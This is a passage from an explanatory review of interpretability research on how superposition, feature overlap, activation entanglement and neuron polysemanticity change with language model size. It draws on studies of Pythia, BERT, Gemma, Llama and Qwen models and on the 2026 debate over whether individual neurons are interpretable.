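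The same reasoning explains how much width a network needs. Each additional active feature adds noise, and having more inactive features makes an extreme reading more likely. Guo and colleagues found that the critical width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the number of active features and n is the total, so it depends heavily on k and only weakly on n.

Extra width helps less under a stricter standard. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear readout has to be accurate for *every* combination of k active features, the required width grows almost as fast as k². Going from 768 to 8,192 dimensions would then allow only about 3.3 times as many active features, rather than 10.7 times.

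Geometry alone therefore doesn't imply that larger models are more entangled. Readings become noisier if the number of active features grows faster than the width, and cleaner if it grows more slowly. A model that grows only by adding layers has no more dimensions per layer for representing features.

### Overlap between tokens in real models

Researchers can inspect some directions in a language model without first finding features. Every token in the vocabulary has a direction in the input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. It also has one in the output head, which scores each possible next token by comparing its direction with the final activation.

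Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the output head to test a theory about why larger models predict text better. They began with a toy model similar to the one above, in which some features were more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights at each step. Strong weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represented only the most common features. Reversing the setting so that small weights grew produced strong superposition, in which the network represented every feature, with overlapping directions.

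Under weak superposition, the loss came from the features that the network ignored, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. Under strong superposition, the loss came from overlap between features. The average squared overlap is about 1/m in a network of width m, and the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the others. At any width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. "Strong" describes how many features a network represents, so a wide network in strong superposition can have less interference than a narrow one.

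Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions in the output head fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width about halved it. They also fitted the models' loss with the formula

loss = C/mᵃ + a part that does not depend on width

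and found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

The overlap measurement is fairly direct evidence that token directions spread out in wider models. It provides little evidence about other features, because the vocabulary is a fixed list and every token has a direction in every model. The comparison excludes any concept that only the larger model represents and anything that happens in the middle layers.

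The fitted exponent is weaker evidence, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers, and that this part might fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues also consider the cause of the match unproven, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

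In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the input embeddings of dozens of open models. For each model, he calculated the cosine between every pair of tokens and used the mean plus two standard deviations as the threshold for how much unrelated tokens can overlap. The models fell into two classes, one with thresholds above 0.2 and the other with thresholds at or below about 0.1.

The high-overlap models were mostly narrow, but nearly all of them also used a single matrix for both the input embedding and the output head. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the threshold drops from 0.21 in the 3B model to 0.075 in the 7B model, far more than the difference in width could explain. A difference between small and large models can therefore come from a design choice that correlates with size.

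Among the low-overlap models, wider ones tended to have lower thresholds. The table below compares some of Guha's values with the threshold for random directions, which would be 2/√m.

| Model | Width | Threshold | Threshold for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
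| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 |

The trend is weak and has exceptions. In Llama 2, the wider model has more overlap. In Llama 3.1, a fourfold increase in width reduces the threshold by only 13%, whereas the threshold for random directions would halve. Part of the reason may be that tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" overlap because they are related, and extra width need not change that. Factors other than width may matter too. Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 235B both have a width of 4,096, but their thresholds are 0.060 and 0.049.

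Guha also estimates each model's representational capacity, the number of directions that could fit in its activation space without exceeding the threshold. To do this, he optimised sets of vectors to be as far apart as possible and fitted a formula to the results:

capacity ≈ m · exp(mε² / 1.29)

Here ε is the overlap threshold. Capacity rises steeply with ε. Guha estimates that, at a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases capacity from 240 million directions to 200 trillion. He concludes that larger models tend to separate directions more cleanly rather than fit in as many as possible. He leaves the cause open. The number of useful concepts may be limited, or the pattern may come from something else that changes with model size.

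The capacity figures are unreliable, as Guha partly acknowledges. The formula above gives about 2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B, while a version with more parameters, which fits his experiments only slightly better, gives 40 million. The formula also describes the *largest* overlap in a set, but Guha defines his threshold so that some pairs of tokens exceed it. The measured overlaps are more informative, though they come from input embeddings in models that differ in much more than width.

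### Which features does a wider model add?

A fixed vocabulary cannot show whether wider models have more features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that they do, because internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts and a model with more capacity can represent more of them. It also points out that larger models need sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries. If this argument is right, superposition persists however large models become.

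Interference depends on how many features are active together, not on how many exist, so it need not increase when a model represents more features. A million extra features that each appear once in a million tokens would add only one active feature to the average token. Interference would grow much more if a larger model represented more about every token, such as its tone, its likely author and its place in an argument. The number of active features is an input to the toy models, so their results can't show which of these happens.

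Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that larger models add rare features in particular. They first trained small networks of different widths on 32 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task depended on its own features, and all the tasks shared one narrow layer. Features in this layer stayed at right angles, unlike those in the toy model of superposition, so any that did not fit were lost. The best use of the layer was to keep the features that reduced the total error most, starting with those for common tasks. Wider networks also had room for the features of rarer tasks.

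They also found that narrow networks forget what they learn about rare tasks. An example of a rare task changes the weights slightly, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next example arrives. A wide network soon almost solves the common tasks, so they produce only weak updates and progress on the rare task survives. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented enough examples at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost what they learned from each batch, while wide ones kept most of it and built on it.

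The researchers repeated the study with OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They varied mainly the width, although the smallest model also had fewer layers. They inserted two invented tasks into ordinary training text. One was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition with arbitrary tokens as numbers. The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to solve new examples, and they represented more of the features the tasks required.

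Huang and colleagues describe the underlying problem as interference between training updates. In the OLMo models, they compared the update from ordinary text with the update that would most improve the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task. The cosine between the two averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that tasks interfere less with each other during training in larger models. It doesn't show that the resulting features overlap less, because features can develop without disturbing each other and still end up with overlapping directions.

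The findings complicate comparisons between models. Rare features tend to have worse directions than common ones. Guo and colleagues found that common features take up more of the available dimensions and receive less noise, and rare features also overlapped more in Li and colleagues' toy transformers. If a larger model adds mostly rare features, its average overlap could rise even while every concept it shares with the smaller model becomes easier to read. A fair comparison would follow the same concepts in both models.

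### What random overlap leaves out

The noise calculation treats features as unrelated, so it covers only what *Spectral Superposition* calls incidental interference. Concepts can also overlap because they occur together.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies such concepts in a toy model that compresses real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800, as the random picture would suggest, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Weight decay favors small weights, and a network can use smaller weights if it exploits correlations between words. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so related concepts may keep overlapping even in models wide enough to separate them.

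Different groups of words also separated at different widths. The names of the months were already almost at right angles to each other at a width where Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A model therefore doesn't stop being entangled at any single width.

The network could recover some words only because of this overlap. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered it very poorly. In 81% of the passages containing it, the surrounding words improved recovery, because words that often occur with "Beatles" pushed the activation in the right direction. A ReLU and a negative offset kept those same words from causing a false detection in passages without "Beatles".

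The √(k/m) formula assumes that positive and negative errors cancel, which may not happen when features are correlated. If 50 active features all belong to one topic, and each overlaps the feature being read by +0.036, their contributions add up to 1.8 instead of the 0.26 expected from random signs. This kind of overlap does not have to shrink as the model gets wider. If five related features each keep a cosine of 0.3 with a sixth, they add 1.5 to its reading at any width.

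Overlap can also arise from shared quantities. The same researchers trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. It stored each city's position as coordinates, so its city vectors formed a map. Keeping only the coordinates lowered accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors in this network because their coordinates are similar, and adding dimensions would not change that.

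## Do measurements show more entanglement in larger models?

Theory cannot settle whether larger models are more entangled, because the answer depends on how many features they keep active and how those features relate to each other. Researchers have also compared the activations of trained models of different sizes. Most of these studies look at whole activations rather than individual features, so they don't require a list of the model's features. For example, they measure whether the activations for one word overlap with those for other words.

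### Measuring overlap with entropy

Henry Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, measures how well a model separates activations with different labels into different regions of activation space. A label can be any known property of a token, such as which token it is, its part of speech, or the bigram (two-word sequence) it belongs to. Entanglement in this sense means that activations with different labels occupy overlapping regions, which is different from overlap between feature directions.

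A small example shows how the score works. Suppose we take one dimension of the activations and cut its range into four equal bins. Half of the activations for "cat" fall in bin 1 and half in bin 2. For all other tokens together, half fall in bin 2 and half in bin 3. The score uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about an activation's bin:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

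Here each p is the share of the activations in one bin, and empty bins add nothing. Each group divides evenly between two bins, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If we mix the groups in equal parts, a quarter of the activations lie in bin 1, half in bin 2 and a quarter in bin 3, which gives 1.5 bits. The disentanglement score is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the groups:

1.5 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5

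Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the other tokens had occupied bins 3 and 4, the mixture would have had 2 bits of entropy and the score would have been 1, meaning complete separation. If they had occupied the same bins as "cat", the score would have been 0. Conklin averages the score over all labels and dimensions.

Comparing clouds one dimension at a time can miss a separation between them. Two long, diagonal clouds can lie side by side without touching and still cover almost the same range in each dimension, so they would score close to 0.

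### Tokens overlap more and phrases overlap less

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) used this score to compare small transformers with widths of 64, 128 and 256. Each had two encoder layers, which read the input, and one decoder layer, which produced the output. The researchers trained the models from scratch on two tasks, turning English sentences into logical formulas and turning questions about films into database queries. They measured the encoder's activations on the training sentences and averaged the results over ten training runs for each size.

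The wider models were more entangled for tokens and parts of speech, but less so for bigrams. There was a lot of overlap in any case. On the film questions, the middle-sized model scored 0.07 for parts of speech, 0.20 for tokens and 0.24 for bigrams.

Both changes may have the same cause. An activation represents a token in its context, so the activations for "bank" in "river bank" and "bank loan" differ. If a model stores more about context, these activations move further apart. The cloud for "bank" as a whole then spreads out and overlaps more with the clouds for other tokens, while the smaller clouds for "river bank" and "bank loan" become more distinct. The thesis gives a similar explanation for changes during training.

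The wider models had more overlap between tokens but still performed better on both tasks. Among the ten runs of the middle-sized model on the film questions, those with less entangled bigrams did better on questions that put familiar words in new combinations, with a correlation of 0.65. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten runs and the model got only about 8% of these questions right.

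### From tiny transformers to Pythia 12B

Conklin's thesis also covers Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. Cutting every dimension into bins would take too much memory for models this wide, so Conklin estimated entropy using 50 points instead of bins. The method scales each activation to length one and places the points at random on the sphere that contains all such vectors. It then divides each activation among the points, giving most of it to the nearest ones. Because this method uses several dimensions at once, it handles diagonal clouds better.

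However, the result depends on the model's width, m. The cosine between an activation and a random point is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.09 at a width of 128 and 0.014 at a width of 5,120. In a wider model, the points are therefore closer to being equally near any activation, which raises the entropy regardless of what the activations represent. To compare models of different widths, Conklin cut the activations into slices of 32 dimensions, measured each slice, and averaged the results over the whole model.

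Conklin ran 256,000 sentences from English Wikipedia through Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Bigrams and trigrams (three-word sequences) were less entangled in the larger models. The larger models also used a greater share of their activation space for context and a smaller share for the token itself. More of the information in their activations matched none of the labels. This remainder could include abstract features of grammar or meaning, or it could be an artefact.

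These measurements show that a typical slice of a larger model separates short phrases better. Bigrams and trigrams are a convenient stand-in for context, so the results provide no direct evidence about concepts such as toxicity or deception. The larger Pythia models are also wider and deeper, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

To separate the two, Conklin turned to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Researchers had released versions of BERT that differ only in width or only in depth:

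| Change to BERT | Tokens | Bigrams and trigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 128 to 768, with 12 layers | More entangled | Less entangled |
| Layers from 2 to 12, with a width of 768 | More entangled | No clear change |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the thesis. It agrees with the results from the small transformers and suggests that extra dimensions, rather than extra layers, help a model keep phrases apart. But even the widest of these BERT models is narrow by current standards.

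Less entangled models do not always perform better. Conklin measured entanglement in 25 copies of BERT that had different random starting weights, then compared it with each copy's performance after further training. Copies with less entangled phrases were slightly worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative (a correlation of −0.20). On a task that depends more on the meaning of whole sentences, the correlation was 0.16, which could be due to chance.

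### A cleaner mechanism in Gemma 2 27B

Overlap between activations does not show how a model uses them. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines the mechanism a model uses to solve puzzles such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,". The answer is Beijing, the capital of the country that contains Shanghai. No country appears in the prompt, so the model could either work out the country first or go directly from the city to the capital.

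The researchers tested this in Gemma 2 27B by copying activity from one prompt into another. One prompt paired places with telephone codes and ended with Oshawa, a city in Canada. The other paired cities with capitals and ended with Florence. They recorded the output of one pair of attention heads on the Oshawa prompt and used it to replace the same heads' output on the Florence prompt. The model then gave substantial probability to Ottawa.

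This result suggests that the heads carried the concept of Canada separately from the kind of answer the prompt required. If they had carried the finished answer to the Oshawa prompt, the model should have moved towards Canada's telephone code. In one set of these tests, the new country's capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's predictions before the swap. Afterwards it ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time.

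The heads' outputs were also similar whenever two prompts involved the same country, whatever the type of question. Outputs for different countries became easier to tell apart as the researchers added examples to the prompt. With only two examples, the countries were already fairly distinct, but the swap often had little effect. A model can therefore represent a concept fairly cleanly without using it for the task.

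Gemma 2 2B had a few heads of the same kind, but their effects were weaker and noisier, and the model solved far fewer puzzles. The study concludes that larger size probably helps a model separate and use such concepts. This is evidence about entanglement in computation, because the larger model had a clearer mechanism for handling the country separately from the type of answer.

Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and these two differ in more than size. Google trained the 27B model on about 13 trillion tokens and the 2B model on about 2 trillion. It is also unclear whether the weak mechanism caused the 2B model's errors. That model may store less information about the cities, in which case even a well-organised mechanism would receive poor input.

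### Do the largest differences matter for prediction?

Scores based on distance rest on the assumption that the largest differences between activations are important. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) found that whether this is true depends on model size. The study covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. It tested whether the distances between activations reflect the directions that the output head reads more than they reflect random sets of directions.

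In the middle layers, the match peaked at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random comparison. In the late layers, it faded during training in models with a width of 1,024 or less, even as their predictions kept improving, but persisted throughout training in models with a width of 2,048 or more. In the Pythia family, this boundary lies between the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models.

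Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the ones the output head uses. Removing those dominant directions restored the match, so the useful structure was still there. For example, suppose activations A and B lead to the same prediction but differ by 10 along a dominant direction that the output head barely uses. A third activation, C, leads to a different prediction but differs from A by only 1. A is then much closer to C than to B. Removing the dominant direction makes A and B coincide but leaves C separate.

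This affects how researchers should measure entanglement, though it is not itself a measurement of entanglement in any of the usual senses. A few directions that hardly affect a small model's predictions could make its late layers look disorganised on a distance-based score. Removing those directions could eliminate part of an apparent difference between small and large models.

In a rewritten version of *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, from November 2026, Xu reported that distance can also be misleading at the output head. Suppose a model is choosing between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising both words' scores by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in the difference between their scores can reverse it.

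To test how much this matters, Xu altered the final activation along the 5% of directions that the output head amplifies least. In ten models, these changes moved the scores for the whole vocabulary less than random changes of the same length did, but they replaced the most likely next token more often, in 25% to 48% of texts compared with 10% to 29%. They also increased prediction error several times as much as the random changes did in every model from the 70-million-parameter Pythia upwards. A researcher who ignores directions because they seem small can therefore miss important ones in models of any size tested so far.

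### How a comparison can mislead

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B and shows how other differences can look like effects of size. The author ran 688 short texts through both models and read their activations with ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The texts came in sets that expressed roughly the same idea in different forms, such as a mathematical statement in symbols and in words. For each model, the author compared the 20 most active latents across the different forms. On average, the forms shared 18.9% of these latents in GPT-2 Small and 60.3% in Gemma.

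Gemma has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but the gap in overlap may not be due to size, because the models also belong to different families and learned from different data. The SAEs differ too, and this alone could explain much of the gap. About 1% of the latents were active on a typical text in GPT-2 Small, compared with between 7% and 38% in Gemma, and the author attributes Gemma's higher overlap to this density. If 12 of the 20 strongest latents respond to almost any text, the overlap will be at least 60% even for unrelated texts. The density depends partly on choices made by the SAE's developers.

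When two texts express the same idea, a latent that represents the idea should be active on both. A high overlap could therefore mean that Gemma has more latents for meaning and fewer for surface form, rather than that its representations are entangled.

The post's other measurements do not show a consistent effect of size either. For "specialist" latents, which respond selectively to one kind of text, the overlap between different forms of the same topic was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Texts on the same topic had more similar patterns of latents than texts on different topics, but the gap between the average cosines was 0.37 in GPT-2 Small and 0.13 in Gemma, so topics are less distinct in the larger model by this measure. However, a separate clustering score favoured topic over form more strongly in Gemma (by 0.080, against 0.042 in GPT-2 Small).

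### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same model family, training data, stage of training, texts, concepts and measurement method, and take activations from equivalent layers. It would also vary width and depth separately. No study described here meets all these conditions, although the BERT experiments come close.

Using one model family matters because developers often make different design choices for small and large models. For example, nearly all of Guha's high-overlap models use a single matrix for both input and output. Training data also matters, since models can represent a concept more cleanly when their training data contains more examples of it, as the toxicity experiments with Olmo-1B suggested.

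The stage of training is harder to match. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. One of their measures was effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. The geometry passed through three phases rather than changing steadily in one direction. In Conklin's BERT experiments, tokens became less entangled during the first 100,000 training steps and then more entangled, while phrases became less entangled.

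Two models of different sizes could therefore appear to differ only because one is at a later stage of training. Training both for the same number of steps may not solve this, because Conklin and Smith found that models of different sizes moved between phases at different times.

The choice of layer and text can matter more than the number of parameters. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Parameter count alone was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and the effect of size reversed between some subject domains. Most of the visible effect appeared in the first few layers and near the end of the model, so a study of only the final layers could find a difference that most of the network lacks.

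The measuring method can also favour wide models by chance. A linear probe can almost always divide 1,000 activations with 5,120 dimensions each into any two groups, even random ones, but with 128 dimensions random groups are almost never separable. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on new examples and repeating the measurement with shuffled labels. When they compare SAEs, they can similarly match dictionary size and sparsity, though a larger model may need a larger dictionary to capture its features equally well.

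Studies also need to cover a wide range of sizes, because a trend in small models may not continue in larger ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared the late layers of 23 models from different families and found that similarity between families grew with size, but mostly below about 1 billion parameters. This similarity is not a measure of entanglement, but the result shows why studies of models with a few hundred million parameters may reveal little about much larger ones. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that growth reorganises how models represent reasoning, which would make extrapolating from small models even less reliable.

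### Which kinds of entanglement change with size?

The evidence on whether larger models are more entangled differs by the kind of entanglement, and these studies don't measure some of the kinds that matter most for editing a model.

| What is entangled | As models grow | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | Falls for token directions, with exceptions | Features in the middle layers |
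| Neurons or latents | Unmeasured by comparisons of whole activations | Matched SAEs for different sizes; counts of interpretable neurons are a separate test |
| Clouds of activations | Rises for tokens in small transformers and BERT, and for parts of speech in small transformers; falls for short phrases in wider models | Subject domains and abstract concepts |
| Effects of interventions | Unmeasured by comparisons of whole activations | Side effects at different sizes, which steering success in Pythia models does not capture |
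| Computation | Appears to fall in one comparison of two Gemma 2 models | More tasks and sizes, and a standard measure |

In wider models, token directions overlap less while token clouds overlap more. These findings are compatible because a token has only one direction in the output head, whereas its cloud contains an activation for every context in which it appears. Extra width can move the directions apart while a richer representation of context spreads out the clouds. A wider model can therefore distinguish tokens more cleanly at its output, even though the region an activation occupies inside the model is a poorer guide to which token it represents.

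## Can the individual neurons of large models be interpreted?

Comparing whole activations cannot show whether single neurons become easier or harder to interpret as models grow. Neurons are appealing to study because the model computes with them directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that only approximates the model. Many researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, as superposition would predict. Work published since October 2026 has reopened the question of whether individual neurons can be interpreted.

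### Early studies of Pythia and GPT-2

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built probes limited to between one and 256 neurons. If a probe detects a concept well using only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. They tested more than 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

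On average, larger models represented a concept with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that scale has two opposing effects. A larger model learns rarer concepts and can give some of them their own neurons, but it can also split a general concept into specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse in the larger model, even though that model's neurons are more specific.

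Many neurons in the early layers were polysemantic. Neurons that fired on a phrase such as "social security" also fired on a huge range of unrelated phrases. A model can still detect the phrase by combining several of these neurons. Suppose three neurons each fire at strength 1 on "social security" and on hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose summed activations worked almost perfectly in this way.

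Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text or code in the Go language. But individual neurons of this kind mattered much less in larger models. Switching off the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. So even though the largest model has a neuron that seems dedicated to French, that neuron explains very little of how the model handles French.

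Bills and colleagues got less encouraging results from automated explanations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about a third of 1%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This is weak evidence that larger models have more polysemantic neurons, because the score also depends on the explainer. More capable models wrote better explanations than weaker ones, and humans wrote better ones than GPT-4. Changing the activation function of the model under study also improved the scores, so architecture matters as well as size.

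### The case that researchers misread polysemantic neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, helped start OpenAI's project on automated explanations. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons had been a mistake. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames problems with the network's architecture and says weak interpretability tools made them look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

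He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata reports that neurons in smaller networks instead covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the essay's most direct test of the effect of size, but it used image networks and depends on a judgement about what counts as one category.

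Cammarata also reinterprets two famous examples. One is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The other is a circuit, a set of connected neurons that perform a task together, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and took it as evidence that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right form.

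He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training, each building on an earlier one. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

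This account changes how we explain such a neuron more than how hard it is to interpret. The label "iy" will still be wrong for some of the text, and switching the neuron off could still affect several uses. But a researcher can hope to discover how those uses are related, whereas features in superposition may share a neuron only because they rarely occur together.

### One main job per pole

Cammarata's estimates for language models count neuron poles, because neurons in many recent models can have large positive or large negative values. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron's value is

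a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector that the layer reads, and g and u are learned lists of weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the second factor determines whether a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a positive value pushes the stream along w and a negative value pushes it the opposite way. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles of a neuron can have different jobs.

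In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Neurons looked much less interpretable in 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But these results come from different models, tools and criteria, so we cannot conclude from them that neurons become more interpretable as models grow.

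The 90% estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations a researcher counts, meaning those that are small compared with its largest. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Including weak activations therefore tends to add related topics, though whether these count as a separate function is partly subjective.

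Researchers can also separate strong activations from weak ones in different ways. Suppose a neuron's largest value on 1,000 tokens is 10, and only five tokens produce a value above 5. A rule that keeps the top 1% of tokens keeps ten, five of which are at half the maximum or less. A rule that keeps values above half the maximum keeps only five. The first rule could reveal a second function that the second rule misses. Cammarata prefers to judge activations against each neuron's own range instead of applying one standard to all neurons. That may suit the neurons better, but it makes the overall percentage harder for others to reproduce.

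A neuron can also appear to have an extra function because of the tool used to interpret it. An automated judge listed unrelated uses for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at earlier text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

### Do the descriptions predict what neurons do?

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) tested these ideas more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the feed-forward part of each layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

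They first tested whether the weak activations affect the model's predictions. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

A simple calculation suggests why the effect is so small. Suppose the 320 strong neurons each push the residual stream by 1, and the other 3,776 each push it by 0.05, all in unrelated directions. The strong pushes add up to √320 ≈ 18, and the weak ones to only 0.05 × √3,776 ≈ 3. If the weak pushes all pointed the same way, however, they would total 189, so they are not necessarily unimportant just because each one is small. The experiment shows that the weak neurons matter little on average, but they could still have larger effects on rare kinds of text.

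Next, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does in the network by tracing which earlier neurons cause it to fire and which later neurons use its output. They then sorted its firings into groups with similar connections, which they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. Some neurons were truly polysemantic.

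Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In a detection test like the one Paulo and colleagues used for latents, a judge model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Even a 5% error rate can cause many false alarms if the neuron seldom fires. If it fires in one passage in 100 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, 10,000 passages would produce 95 correct detections and 495 false alarms.

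In the harder simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's value at each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. On strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could remove 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean that the predictions removed about 0.006. Unlike a correlation score, this test gives more weight to activity that affects the model's output.

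The agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This is good evidence that they had identified something that activates the neuron, although the neuron could still have a second, rare use.

All these tests worked best on strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence came from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and descriptions also fitted those values most closely. The label for the Golden Gate Bridge latent likewise fitted strong activations best. A short description can therefore account for most of a neuron's influence and still be wrong about much of the text that activates it only weakly.

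The choice of text matters too, because neurons that look simple on ordinary text may look less simple in unfamiliar situations. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on LessWrong.

### Judging neurons by their output

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still make the same contribution to the model's answer each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

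Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. These findings weaken the case that polysemantic neurons are unreadable, but they don't mean that each neuron can be used as an independent control, because switching off the "John" neuron could affect both answers.

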